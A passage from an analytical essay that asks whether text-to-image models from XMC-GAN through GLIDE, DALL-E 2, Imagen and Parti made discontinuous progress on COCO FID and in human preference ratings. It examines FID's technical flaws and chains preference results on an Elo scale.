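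XMC-GAN, from Google, added contrastive losses, which reward the generator when a picture fits its own caption better than it fits the other captions in the batch. CLIP learns from the same kind of comparison. LAFITE trains a GAN on slightly randomised CLIP embeddings of images, so it needs no captions during training, and users can then give it the CLIP embedding of a sentence instead. Make-A-Scene, a non-GAN model from Meta, first generates a map of which object goes where and then a picture to fit the map.

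### The jump of January 2021

From AttnGAN to DF-GAN, the best score fell from 35.49 to 21.42 in 33 months, or 2.75 years. On a logarithmic scale the yearly rate is

ln(35.49 / 21.42) / 2.75 ≈ 0.184

which is a fall of about 17% a year. A model that OpenCodePapers, a public leaderboard, lists in between fits this line closely. OP-GAN scored 24.70 in October 2019, when the line stands at 25.0. DM-GAN was well behind it, with 32.64 at a time when the line had reached about 27.

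XMC-GAN then took the record from 21.42 to 9.33. At the earlier rate, that gain is worth

ln(21.42 / 9.33) / 0.184 ≈ 4.5 years

XMC-GAN came only five months after DF-GAN, which put it about 4.1 years ahead of the trend. No GAN-to-diffusion comparison on ImageNet showed a lead this large when the rate of progress was measured on the same series.

But the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the trend begins with StackGAN, the earlier rate is 29% a year, and XMC-GAN's gain is worth only about 2.5 years of progress. The scores for the older GANs are also uncertain. OpenAI scored them again for the DALL-E paper and published the results as curves. For *CogView*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) read the values off those curves and got 35.2 for AttnGAN and 26.5 for both DM-GAN and DF-GAN. Those values are six points better for DM-GAN than in its own paper, and five points worse for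 DF-GAN than in the usual tables.

The table shows how many years early XMC-GAN arrived, after subtracting the five months, for each combination of trend and scale.

| Earlier trend | The score itself | Logarithm | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN to DF-GAN | 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AttnGAN to DF-GAN | 1.9 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| DM-GAN to DF-GAN | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| AttnGAN to DF-GAN, OpenAI's measurements | 5.0 | 9.7 | 20.1 |

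XMC-GAN is early in all twelve cases, and no step on ImageNet was early so consistently. I put little weight on the bottom row, because it compares OpenAI's measurements of the old GANs with the developers' own score for XMC-GAN. In the other rows, XMC-GAN is roughly two to four years early on the logarithmic scale. The figure could be higher, because Tao and colleagues revised their paper as late as 2022. If the 21.42 comes from a revision, GANs had improved more slowly by August 2020 than the calculation assumes.

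A step of this size wasn't new, though. AttnGAN had cut StackGAN's score by 52% in eleven months, nearly the same proportion as XMC-GAN's 56%, and had raised the best Inception Score on COCO, where higher is better, by 170%. XMC-GAN looks so exceptional in the second row mainly because a trend that starts at AttnGAN leaves out that earlier improvement. Progress on COCO was uneven. The score halved twice in about four years, and the steady rate of 17% a year describes only the slower period in between.

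The older GANs could also have been improved easily. In July 2021 another team added its own contrastive loss to two of them. According to OpenCodePapers, AttnGAN's FID fell from 35.49 to 23.93 and DM-GAN's from 32.64 to 20.79, about a third each. At 17% a year, a drop that large would take more than two years. Much of XMC-GAN's jump probably came from its contrastive loss too, and somebody could probably have made that improvement earlier.

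### The record after XMC-GAN

If the score had kept falling by 17% a year from XMC-GAN's 9.33, it would have reached 8.0 in November 2021, 7.5 in March 2022 and 7.3 in May 2022. In those months, LAFITE scored 8.12, Make-A-Scene 7.55 and Imagen 7.27. The close match must be partly luck, because two laboratories' scores for the same GAN can differ by five points. Still, the overall record shows no acceleration in the months when DALL-E 2 and Imagen appeared. Imagen's improvement on Make-A-Scene would have taken about 0.2 years at the earlier rate, close to the two months that separated them.

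The OpenCodePapers leaderboard lists TLDM, a shortened diffusion process, with an FID of 6.29 in February 2022. If that date is right, TLDM was about a year ahead of the trend and Imagen never held the record. But the leaderboard seems to date scores by the first version of a paper, and researchers often add results when they revise, so I doubt the score is that old.

Parti is the large exception to the trend, but only after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, in this case COCO. Without COCO training it scored 7.23, slightly better than Imagen and again on the trend line. After fine-tuning it scored 3.22, which cut the record by 56% within a month of Imagen. That gain equals about 4.4 years of progress at the old rate and is as big as XMC-GAN's.

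This second jump is harder to interpret. The GANs in the trained column learned from COCO's 80,000 training photographs, while Parti learned from an enormous collection of web images before it trained on COCO. Google published no fine-tuned score for Imagen, and OpenAI published none for DALL-E 2. Fine-tuning would probably have lowered those models' scores a lot too, and the jump might then have come from several models or in an earlier month.

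Fine-tuning can also improve the score without improving the pictures. *CogView2* (2022), which describes an autoregressive model from China, reports that the model's FID fell from 24.0 to 17.5 over 7,500 training steps on COCO, while human raters judged the images to be getting worse. The model had picked up COCO's style. This may not have happened to Parti, but its FID of 3.22 is weak evidence of a leap in quality.

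### DALL-E's two scores

The size of the zero-shot improvement depends on DALL-E's starting FID, which differs between published tables. Saharia and colleagues list it as 17.89 in the Imagen paper, while OpenAI's own GLIDE and DALL-E 2 papers give about 28.

The lower number, 17.89, is almost certainly a mistake. The DALL-E paper, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), reported an FID within two points of the best earlier model it tested. Ding and colleagues read its curves as 26.5 for the best GANs and 27.5 for DALL-E, a one-point gap that fits this description. A score of 17.89 would have put DALL-E almost nine points ahead of the best GANs, and OpenAI would hardly have reported such a lead as coming within two points.

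Ding and colleagues also read DALL-E's Inception Score off the same figure, and it was 17.9. So the Imagen table probably has an Inception Score in its FID column. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but I can't think of a better explanation for the two numbers matching to the first decimal place.

Using the wrong score for DALL-E makes any break look smaller and later. From the correct score of 28, GLIDE's 12.24 is a fall of 56%, which would have taken 4.5 years at the GANs' old rate. It took eleven months, so GLIDE was about 3.6 years ahead of that trend. From the incorrect 17.89, the fall is only 32%, and GLIDE was little more than a year ahead. With the correct score, about 60% of the improvement from DALL-E to Imagen, on a logarithmic scale, had happened by the time GLIDE appeared in December 2021. With the wrong one, most of it appears to come in the spring of 2022, when the public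 began to notice these systems.

### A series with no past

Those figures for GLIDE use the rate of the COCO-trained GANs, because the zero-shot series starts with DALL-E and has no rate of its own. None of the comparison tables contains a zero-shot COCO score from before 2021. Earlier GAN researchers had tested their models on kinds of birds missing from the training set, but the photographs of those birds still came from the same collection.

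The first year's scores don't give a reliable trend. DALL-E scored about 28 in January 2021, CogView 27.1 in May and LAFITE 26.94 in November, a fall of 4.5% a year. GLIDE halved the score a month later, which would put it 17 years ahead of that trend, well past AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. But if DALL-E scored 27.5, as Ding and colleagues report, GLIDE would be 32 years ahead. Because the estimate nearly doubles when one input changes by half a point, it can't show whether there was a discontinuity. The three earlier models also worked in quite different ways, and their scores differed by less than the usual measurement error.

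The gap between zero-shot models and models trained on COCO is more informative. In January 2021, DALL-E's score of 28 was three times XMC-GAN's, a gap that would take six years to close if zero-shot scores fell 17% a year.

| Date | Best zero-shot FID | Best trained FID | Gap in years of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | about 28 (DALL-E) | 9.33 (XMC-GAN) | 6.0 |
| December 2021 | 12.24 (GLIDE) | 8.12 (LAFITE) | 2.2 |
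| April 2022 | 10.39 (DALL-E 2) | 7.55 (Make-A-Scene) | 1.7 |
| May 2022 | 7.27 (Imagen) | 7.55 (Make-A-Scene) | −0.2 |

Zero-shot models made up six years in sixteen months, and GLIDE alone accounts for well over half of that. This is the best evidence for a break in the COCO scores. The mistaken score of 17.89 would make the starting gap only 3.5 years.

Training on COCO was a large advantage. LAFITE is the clearest example, because the same design scored 8.12 with COCO training and 26.94 without it. A zero-shot model had to overcome a similar handicap to match the trained models, while also being able to attempt prompts unlike anything in COCO. When Ramesh and colleagues presented DALL-E, they claimed that a model trained on images and text from the web could compete with models trained for the test, not that it set a record on the benchmark.

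That claim was only partly true in early 2021. Ramesh and colleagues compared DALL-E with AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN, but XMC-GAN, published six weeks earlier, had already scored far better than all three. On the bird photographs, where the specialised GANs had a narrow subject to learn, DALL-E's FID was nearly 40 points worse than that of the best GAN.

However, plain FID penalized DALL-E because the network that compresses its images loses fine detail. When Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real and the generated images, DALL-E beat the three GANs by about six points, so it was apparently better at the overall arrangement of a scene and worse at texture. Human raters preferred it to DF-GAN about nine times out of ten. GLIDE scored worse than XMC-GAN but produced more realistic pictures in its developers' side-by-side examples. XMC-GAN's 4.5 years therefore didn't simply measure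 how good the pictures looked.

### After 2022

Progress on the benchmark slowed after Imagen and Parti reached scores of 7.2 to 7.3. The best later zero-shot scores on OpenCodePapers are 6.75 for ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 in October 2022, 6.61 for RAPHAEL in May 2023 and 6.21 for ConPreDiff in January 2024. The record fell by about 9% a year from Parti to ConPreDiff, half the earlier rate. GANs became competitive again on this benchmark too, though they did not take the record. GigaGAN, which was not trained on COCO, scored 9.09 in March 2023, better than DALL-E 2's score eleven months earlier.

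For models trained on COCO, the leaderboard's best score is 5.00, from October 2024. It doesn't list Parti's 3.22, which would still be ahead.

By then the developers of leading models had mostly lost interest in the test. Saharia and colleagues had already complained in 2022 that COCO's captions cover too narrow a range to show how models differ. Raters judged that Imagen's pictures matched those captions almost as well as the real photographs did, leaving very little room for improvement. Saharia and colleagues' replacement, DrawBench, has 200 prompts in 11 categories, including counting, colours, spatial relations, lettering and misspelt words. It uses human raters instead of a formula to decide which model did better.

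Later tests kept the difficult prompts and often automated the judging. GenEval, from 2023, runs an object detector on each picture to check that the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. DPG-Bench uses long, dense descriptions and has another AI model answer questions about the result. Alibaba reported scores on both for Qwen-Image in 2025. Developers now tend to cite public arenas for overall rankings, such as the one run by Artificial Analysis, where visitors choose between pictures from two unnamed models. FID on COCO is still used mainly in research on faster sampling. SiD-LSG, a 2024 method that compresses a diffusion model's many steps into one, scored 8.15, which would have been a zero-shot record in April 2022.

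## Can FID hide or exaggerate a break?

FID can hide a break or exaggerate one. A model can make more convincing pictures and still get a worse score, and a score can improve by two thirds with no visible change in the pictures. In the move from GANs to diffusion models, FID seems to have hidden more improvement than it exaggerated, so the ImageNet and COCO series probably understate how much realism improved. Some differences between scores in both series are also too small to mean anything, because changing the software or the number of images can shift a score by more than many published improvements.

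### Better pictures, worse score

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Model A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 0.5² = 0.25. Model B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so it scores 0.6² = 0.36.

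A has the better score but makes more odd pictures. Values above 2 occur in 2.3% of real images, 6.7% of A's and almost none of B's. Raters who see one picture at a time would therefore favour B.

Guidance makes a diffusion model's pictures more polished but less varied, which is why GLIDE's best FID came at a guidance scale of 1.5 rather than the 3.0 used in its human comparisons. OpenAI reported DALL-E 2's FID at a scale of 1.25, and Google reported Imagen's at 1.35. The COCO scores therefore come from more varied and less polished pictures than the ones GLIDE's raters saw, and probably than the ones in the companies' announcements.

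The penalty can be large. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested DiT, the diffusion transformer of December 2022, on ImageNet. Its FID was 2.80 at a guidance scale of 1.5 and 17.24 at 4.0, yet people more often mistook the pictures made at 4.0 for real ones. With an FID of 17.24, DiT would look far worse than BigGAN did in 2018.

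This effect hides progress. If developers had published FID at the settings people preferred, the models of 2022 might have looked worse than earlier ones. But the same effect occurs in GANs, since the truncation trick tripled StyleGAN's FID while making its faces more convincing. As long as developers report each model's best-scoring setting, lost variety doesn't clearly favour either family.

### A score tied to ImageNet's categories

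FID uses features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. To investigate how much this affects the score, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, computed the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more picture and traced which parts of it changed the FID most. The most influential parts were usually outside the face, such as a seat belt or a bow tie, because ImageNet has no category for people or faces.

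The researchers then lowered the FID without changing the generator. They drew 50,000 pictures from 250,000 faces made by StyleGAN2, using a program to adjust each picture's chance of selection until the FID was as low as possible. On FFHQ, it fell by 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78. The pictures with the highest chances of selection had visible faults about as often as those with the lowest. The distance fell by only 4% when the researchers measured it with CLIP's features instead of Inception's. GANs had been lowering the FID on FFHQ by 38% a year, so the 66% drop would count as 2.3 years of progress.

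Developers don't normally select pictures this way, but a GAN can gain a similar advantage if its discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained one such model, Projected FastGAN, on faces until its FID and variety were about the same as StyleGAN2's, but its faces were clearly more distorted.

StyleGAN-XL, the GAN that took back the ImageNet record in February 2022, also trains with pretrained networks. On FFHQ, its faces fooled people 16% of the time, compared with 20% for a version of StyleGAN2 nearly two years older, even though Stein and colleagues measured a lower (better) FID for StyleGAN-XL, 2.26 versus 5.30. StyleGAN-XL's lead on ImageNet is harder to dismiss because it held when its developers measured it with features from an untrained network, a check that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also recommend.

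Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect the same problem wherever an ImageNet classifier is used in sampling, which would include classifier guidance. Diffusion models needed classifier guidance to beat BigGAN-deep on FID in May 2021, so FID could have exaggerated the win. Human ratings are a better guide here, and they suggest that diffusion was ahead even without guidance.

### What people saw

Stein and colleagues ran what they believed was then the largest human study of image generators. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses to pictures from 41 models, each trained on one of four datasets. As in the HYPE study, participants judged each picture as real or fake, and a model's error rate is the share of wrong answers. The table pairs some of the GANs and diffusion models and gives FIDs that Stein and colleagues calculated themselves.

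| Dataset | Model | FID (lower is better) | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BigGAN-deep | 7.94 | 16% |
| ImageNet | Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model, no guidance | 11.84 | 27% |
| LSUN bedrooms | StyleGAN | 2.65 | 22% |
| LSUN bedrooms | Ho and colleagues' diffusion model of 2020 | 5.18 | 27% |
| LSUN bedrooms | Projected GAN | 2.23 | 14% |
| LSUN bedrooms | Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model | 2.20 | 39% |

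On ImageNet, the unguided diffusion model had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep but fooled people far more often. The diffusion model therefore needed guidance to beat BigGAN-deep on FID, but apparently not to produce more realistic pictures. On bedrooms, Projected GAN and the diffusion model had practically the same FID, but the diffusion model fooled people almost three times as often. This fits the problem that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found, since Projected GAN's discriminator also relies on pretrained features.

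The 2020 diffusion model may already have been as realistic as StyleGAN on bedrooms, even though its FID was twice as high. The five-point difference in error rate is too small to be certain, because each rate has a standard error of about two points. If the difference is real, diffusion caught up in realism on bedrooms about a year before it took the lead in FID.

Across all the models, people had significantly higher error rates with diffusion images than with GAN images on three datasets. But the two families tied on FFHQ, where the model with the best FID, a GAN called StyleNAT, also fooled people most often.

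Unlike the error rate, FID rewards variety, so the GANs might have scored well on it by producing more varied pictures. Stein and colleagues tested this by measuring the variety within each ImageNet category. GigaGAN matched the variety of the real photographs less closely than most diffusion models did, but its FID was better. They also ruled out that people were mistaking unusual pictures for fakes.

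The fault seems to lie in the features FID uses rather than in its formula. Stein and colleagues used the same formula with features from DINOv2, a network trained on photographs without category labels. BigGAN-deep then scored 401 and the unguided diffusion model 203, which matches the raters' judgments. By this measure, diffusion had halved BigGAN-deep's distance from real images by May 2021, so FID hid much of the gain.

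*Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, by contrast, reports human ratings that put BigGAN-deep ten points ahead of the same unguided model. Stein and colleagues object that those raters had no training period and didn't know the dataset, and that the term "photo-realistic" is ambiguous. Stein's study deserves more weight because its task was better defined and it had ten times as many participants, but the size of diffusion's lead remains uncertain. The study also left out models trained on outside data, so it doesn't cover DALL-E 2 or Imagen.

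### Software and sample size

Inception takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so computing FID requires resizing images of any other size. This alone hides one of the most visible changes of 2022, the increase in resolution. DALL-E 2 and Imagen produced images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but FID can't measure detail that is lost when they shrink to 299 by 299.

Resizing can also add errors. A good method blurs the image slightly before it discards pixels, because otherwise fine patterns turn into jagged artefacts. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank one set of real face photographs twice, once with a method that blurred properly and once with the standard method in two common FID programs. The FID between the two results should have been close to 0 but was 4.3, more than the 2.98 they measured between StyleGAN2's faces and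 real ones.

StyleGAN2's FID varied little, from 2.68 to 2.99, when the real and generated images were resized with the same method. The same generator can score 7.45 if one team resizes the real photographs and another team resizes its generated images differently.

File format also affects FID. The church photographs in LSUN came as JPEG files, whose compression leaves faint traces. Parmar and colleagues improved StyleGAN2's FID on churches from 4.00 to 3.48 just by saving its output as JPEGs. GANs had been improving by 8% a year on churches, so changing the file format improved FID by as much as about 20 months of progress had.

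FID also depends on how many images one uses. Inception's 2,048 features have a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a few thousand pictures give only a noisy estimate of it. The errors don't cancel out, because FID is a curved function of these estimates, so on average they make the score worse. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the score from N images is approximately

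FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K / N

where FID_∞ is the score with unlimited images and K differs between generators. Suppose model A has a true score of 8 and a K of 20,000, while model B has a true score of 9 and a K of 5,000. With 10,000 images, A scores 10 and B scores 9.5, so B appears better. With 50,000 images, A scores 8.4 and B scores 9.1. Chong and Forsyth saw such a reversal between two GANs with exactly the same design. Agreeing on a fixed number of images therefore doesn't remove the problem. They recommend calculating FID at several sample sizes and extending the line to an infinite number.

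In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' tests, one StyleGAN2 face generator scored 8.31 with 10,000 images and 5.30 with 50,000. Applying the formula to these scores gives a K of about 37,600, which means an error of about 1.3 points with the 30,000 images that researchers often use for COCO. If all COCO scores contained an error of that size, the true fall from GLIDE to Imagen would be 45% instead of the reported 41%, so the error would hide a little of the progress. If K differed between models, the error could hide or exaggerate the progress.

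These technical errors have no consistent direction, so they can't explain why diffusion did well or badly overall. But they make the smallest gaps on COCO meaningless. Parti's score of 7.23 is not evidence that it was better than Imagen, which scored 7.27, and Imagen's 4% improvement over Make-A-Scene is also within the possible error. XMC-GAN's gain of 12 points is too large to come from resizing alone, although its exact size is uncertain.

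### When the order reverses

FID uses only the mean and covariance of the features, which fully describe a batch only if it follows a Gaussian. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues checked the features of 30,000 COCO photographs with three standard tests, all of which rejected a Gaussian. This is expected, because a good classifier sorts pictures into separate clusters. The paper also constructs an example in which one round cluster of points splits into four that move apart while the overall mean and covariance stay the same, so the formula gives a distance of 0 throughout.

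They then tested FID on Muse, a Google text-to-image model that refines each picture in repeated passes. They compared the full model, which used 24 passes for the basic picture and 8 to enlarge it, with a version stopped after 20 and 3. Three raters looked at each pair of pictures, for more than 1,600 prompts, and chose the full model 92.5% of the time and the shortened one 6.9%. Yet the shortened model had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40. At COCO's old rate of 17% a year, that difference would count as almost ten months of progress, even though the pictures were worse. This was only one model, so the result shows that such a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

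Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement called CMMD, which uses CLIP's description of each image and doesn't assume a Gaussian. It starts with a similarity between two images,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2 · 10²))

where x and y are their CLIP embeddings. Identical images get 1, and very different ones get a value closer to 0. CMMD adds the average similarity among real images to the average among generated images, subtracts twice the average between the two groups, and multiplies the result by 1,000. If the averages were 0.60 within each group and 0.55 between them, the result before multiplication would be 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.10. If the generator made the same picture every time, the average within its group would rise to 1 and the result to 0.50, so CMMD also penalises lost variety. On Muse it agreed with the raters, giving 0.721 to the full model and 0.951 to the shortened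 one (lower is better). It might, however, be too kind to generators such as DALL-E 2 and LAFITE, which trained on CLIP embeddings.

FID has the same problem with finished models. *SDXL* (2023) describes a successor to Stable Diffusion that people clearly preferred to versions 1.5 and 2.1, yet it had the worst FID of the three on 10,000 COCO captions. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which presents a large dataset of users' choices between generated images, reports a correlation of −0.900 between models' performance on FID and human ratings on COCO captions, meaning that models with better FIDs tended to lose. Such a strong negative correlation is surprising, because FID ignores the prompt and so might be expected to have no relationship to people's choices.

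A likely explanation is that COCO contains ordinary snapshots, while people tend to choose polished pictures. As a model learns to make attractive images, its output then looks less like the test photographs. Stronger guidance may add to this effect. Whatever the cause, FID on COCO probably hides progress among good models, and some of the slowdown in the record after Imagen may come from the benchmark rather than the technology.

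### CLIP score and generators that use CLIP

Many papers reported an average CLIP score alongside FID to measure how well pictures matched their prompts. But the score is not an independent test if CLIP also helped make the pictures.

Some of the changes CLIP guidance makes to an image add the requested object, while others only exploit CLIP's mistakes. CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod, so a generator given the prompt "an iPod" could raise its score by writing the word on an apple. It could also add patterns that mean nothing to a person. GLIDE's developers suspected something similar, because CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score more than classifier-free guidance did, but people judged that its images matched their captions less well.

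Testing with a second CLIP model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Using CLIP to choose the best of many pictures, as OpenAI did with 512 DALL-E pictures per caption, also raises the CLIP score automatically. The score could therefore exaggerate the progress of 2021, when many systems used CLIP in one of these ways.

The CLIP score can also hide progress. CLIP has trouble matching colours to objects, so a model that learns to put the red cube on the blue one may gain very little. In *SDXL*, the CLIP score rose only slightly over earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, although human raters clearly preferred the new model.

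### What FID can still show

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticize FID but still find it useful. They write that very high values are a reliable sign of failed training, and that the score is dependable for following a single training run. Citing people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, they also report that small changes to one model that improve its FID generally improve its pictures too. FID is less reliable for comparing very different designs, such as GANs and diffusion models.

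FID also ranks large differences well. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, Stein and colleagues found that FID and human judgement broadly agreed.

| Model | FID on CIFAR-10 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Residual flow | 48.29 | 9% |
| WGAN-GP | 26.25 | 17% |
| BigGAN-deep | 3.91 | 39% |
| PFGM++ (related to diffusion) | 1.79 | 44% |

On this evidence, the tenfold fall in FID on COCO, from StackGAN's 74.05 to Imagen's 7.27, reflects a real improvement. The two halvings in between are less reliable. XMC-GAN beat GLIDE on FID but apparently not in realism, so FID probably exaggerated XMC-GAN's improvement relative to those of later models. FID probably also overstates GLIDE's gain over DALL-E, because the loss of fine detail in DALL-E's images worsened its score.

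Consistent code removes some of the other errors. Parmar and colleagues released a library, clean-fid, that resizes every image in the same way and includes ready-made statistics for common datasets. It makes two laboratories' scores comparable, though it can't correct Inception's features or the Gaussian assumption. FID is also cheaper than a large human study. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends automatic scores as a reproducible baseline where such studies are impractical, while acknowledging that some criticism of FID is valid.

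### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use FID. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (October 2026) calls it a standard tool and warns that sample size still distorts comparisons between models. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes it as a convenient stand-in for a true distance between sets of images and calls its limitations "structural".

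Replacing Inception with another network doesn't solve all of FID's problems. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, because these don't change what the object is, while people notice them immediately. By this argument, versions of FID that use CLIP or DINOv2 features still have much of the same problem. The JPEG results show that Inception's features do respond to fine detail, but they don't weight it as people do.

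Some researchers now combine several networks to evaluate generators on ImageNet. *AdvFD* (2026) measures the distance with six, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. It divides each distance by the value for real validation photographs, which is 1.68 for Inception and 14.19 for DINOv2, and averages the six results. An FID of 3.36, for example, counts as 2, and a generator whose images are as close to the training data as real photographs are scores about 1. Using several networks makes it harder for a generator to score well by exploiting one network's mistakes. Yang and colleagues, who trained a generator directly on the formula, also conclude that FID alone isn't enough, and note that results depend on the choice of networks.

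Researchers increasingly test text-to-image models on prompts that people actually write, and score the images with models that predict what people prefer. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, uses 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, 500 from Google's Parti set, and the HPSv2 collection, whose 3,200 prompts cover animation, concept art, paintings and photographs. The second version of Pick-a-Pic also contains more than 850,000 pairs of images, with a person's choice for each. Pick-a-Pic's creators used the original version to train PickScore, a model that predicts which image people will choose. Its correlation with human ratings on COCO captions was 0.917. A generator trained to raise such a score can also learn to exploit its mistakes, so developers still need new human comparisons to check that the images have improved.

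## Do human ratings of realism and prompt fidelity show a jump?

Human ratings show two large gains during 2021, one from DALL-E in January and one from GLIDE in December. When OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, raters found it about as realistic as GLIDE and slightly worse at matching captions. In May, Google's Imagen clearly beat DALL-E 2 on harder prompts. So the largest measured gains came before most of the public had heard of these systems. It is hard to say how many years of earlier progress those gains equal, because the tests that link these models include only one GAN.

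### Putting preference rates on one scale

OpenAI's raters compared DALL-E with a GAN, GLIDE with DALL-E, and DALL-E 2 with GLIDE. Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, make it possible to join such results. If a model wins a share p of its comparisons with another model, its lead is

lead = 400 log10(p / (1 − p))

A preference rate of 50% converts to 0 Elo points, and a rate of 87% converts to 400 log10(0.87 / 0.13) ≈ 330. Unlike preference rates, Elo points can be added across comparisons. If raters prefer model B to model A 76% of the time, B leads by 200 points. If they prefer model C to B equally often, C should lead A by 400 points and be preferred to it 91% of the time. Adding points works only if the tests measure the same quality in roughly the same way.

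| Comparison | Newer model first public | Realism | Elo | Caption match | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E against DF-GAN | January 2021 | 90.0% | +382 | 93.3% | +458 |
| GLIDE against DALL-E | December 2021 | 87% | +330 | 69% | +139 |
| DALL-E 2 against GLIDE | April 2022 | 48.9% | −8 | 45.3% | −33 |

The three steps add up to 704 points on realism, all from the first two steps. More than three quarters of the total for caption match came with DALL-E in January 2021.

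DALL-E beat DF-GAN even though, according to the textbook-style survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its photorealism was still relatively low and its pictures of realistic situations rarely deceived human evaluators. DALL-E's results also benefited from CLIP, which picked the best of 512 pictures for each caption.

### What GLIDE improved

Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL-E under several conditions, with 1,000 comparisons for each quality. The table shows how often raters preferred GLIDE when DALL-E ran at a temperature of 0.85. Temperature controls how randomly an autoregressive model picks each token.

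| Condition | Realism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by CLIP | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP selects DALL-E's best pictures | 87% | 69% |
| CLIP selects DALL-E's best pictures, and GLIDE's are blurred | 66% | 61% |

At a temperature of 1.0, GLIDE won by slightly more in every condition.

Using CLIP to select among DALL-E's pictures reduced GLIDE's lead on caption match from 241 points to 139, but the selected pictures didn't look more realistic. GLIDE won without this selection, so it also needed far less computation per usable picture.

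For the last row, Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the network that DALL-E used to compress images, which removed fine detail. GLIDE's lead on realism fell from 330 points to 115, so about two thirds of the lead came from sharper detail. The remaining 115 points, together with a 78-point lead on caption match, are a better estimate of how much GLIDE improved the content and layout of the pictures. The gain is real, but a reader who saw only the headline figure of 87% would greatly overestimate it.

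### What DALL-E 2 added

On realism, DALL-E 2's 48.9% has a margin of error of 3.1 points, which puts it between 29 Elo points below GLIDE and 14 above. On caption match, the range is 12 to 54 points below GLIDE, which suggests a small loss.

DALL-E 2's clear gain over GLIDE was in variety. Ramesh and colleagues showed raters a grid of 16 pictures from each model for the same caption and asked which grid was more diverse. Raters chose DALL-E 2's 70.5% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 151 Elo points. Strong guidance makes GLIDE's pictures for one caption converge on similar colours, sizes and camera angles. DALL-E 2 avoids much of this because its prior sets the content first, and guiding the decoder then improves the picture without changing that content.

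With its guidance scale lowered to 2.0, GLIDE came very close to DALL-E 2 on realism and caption match but still produced less varied pictures.

The raters compared 256-by-256-pixel pictures, so their ratings don't reflect DALL-E 2's final resolution of 1,024 by 1,024. For a user who wanted a detailed picture, DALL-E 2 improved on GLIDE more than these ratings show.

### How reliable is the chain?

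The first step may be much smaller than 382 points, because Ramesh and colleagues counted majority votes among five raters. If each rater independently prefers DALL-E 75% of the time, at least three of the five will prefer it in about 90% of pairs. Assuming independent raters, DALL-E's lead over DF-GAN is about 190 points on realism and 230 on caption match. If the raters nearly always agreed with each other, the majority-vote figures are about right. The actual leads are probably between these two sets of estimates.

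*Make-A-Scene* (2022), which presents Meta's autoregressive model, also reports majority votes, with five raters judging each of 500 image pairs. The raters preferred Meta's model to DALL-E and CogView on quality, realism and caption match. But Meta had to build its own version of DALL-E for the test, so the result is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

Tests that allow ties give smaller leads than tests that force a choice, which is the opposite of the effect of majority votes. GLIDE's raters could say that neither picture was significantly better, which counted as half a win for each model. If raters choose A in 60% of pairs, B in 20% and neither in 20%, A's win rate is 70%, a lead of 147 points. Leaving out the ties would raise it to 75%, a lead of 191 points.

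OpenAI compared DALL-E 2 directly with the original DALL-E, which provides a check on the chain through GLIDE. Raters preferred the newer model 88.8% of the time on realism and 71.7% on caption match. The chain predicts about 86% and 65%, which is 38 Elo points too low on realism and 55 too low on caption match. Errors of that size could turn DALL-E 2's small losses to GLIDE into wins, but they couldn't erase the gains of 2021.

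Part of the mismatch may come from different versions of DALL-E 2. The showcase pictures in its paper came from a production version, and the paper doesn't say that its raters judged the same one. Sampling settings also affect ratings. In GLIDE's tests, classifier-free guidance raised scores by 171 points for realism and 217 for caption match, compared with no guidance. For the comparison with DALL-E 2, OpenAI chose both models' settings using an automatic estimate of realism and kept them for the caption test. Settings chosen for caption match might have given a different result.

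OpenAI ran all three tests on its own models, and other developers sometimes got very different results. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) describes Katherine Crowson's method of steering an image generator with CLIP. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave its pictures an average of 4.6 for matching the prompt, against 3.3 for GLIDE guided by CLIP, even though the developers used the best of five pictures from GLIDE. But they tested OpenAI's small public version of GLIDE, not the one in the chain, and used only about a dozen prompts.

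### Were the gains faster than earlier progress?

The chain includes only one GAN, so we can't extrapolate from an earlier rate of improvement. We can still calculate how fast GANs would have had to improve for GLIDE's ratings to continue a steady trend.

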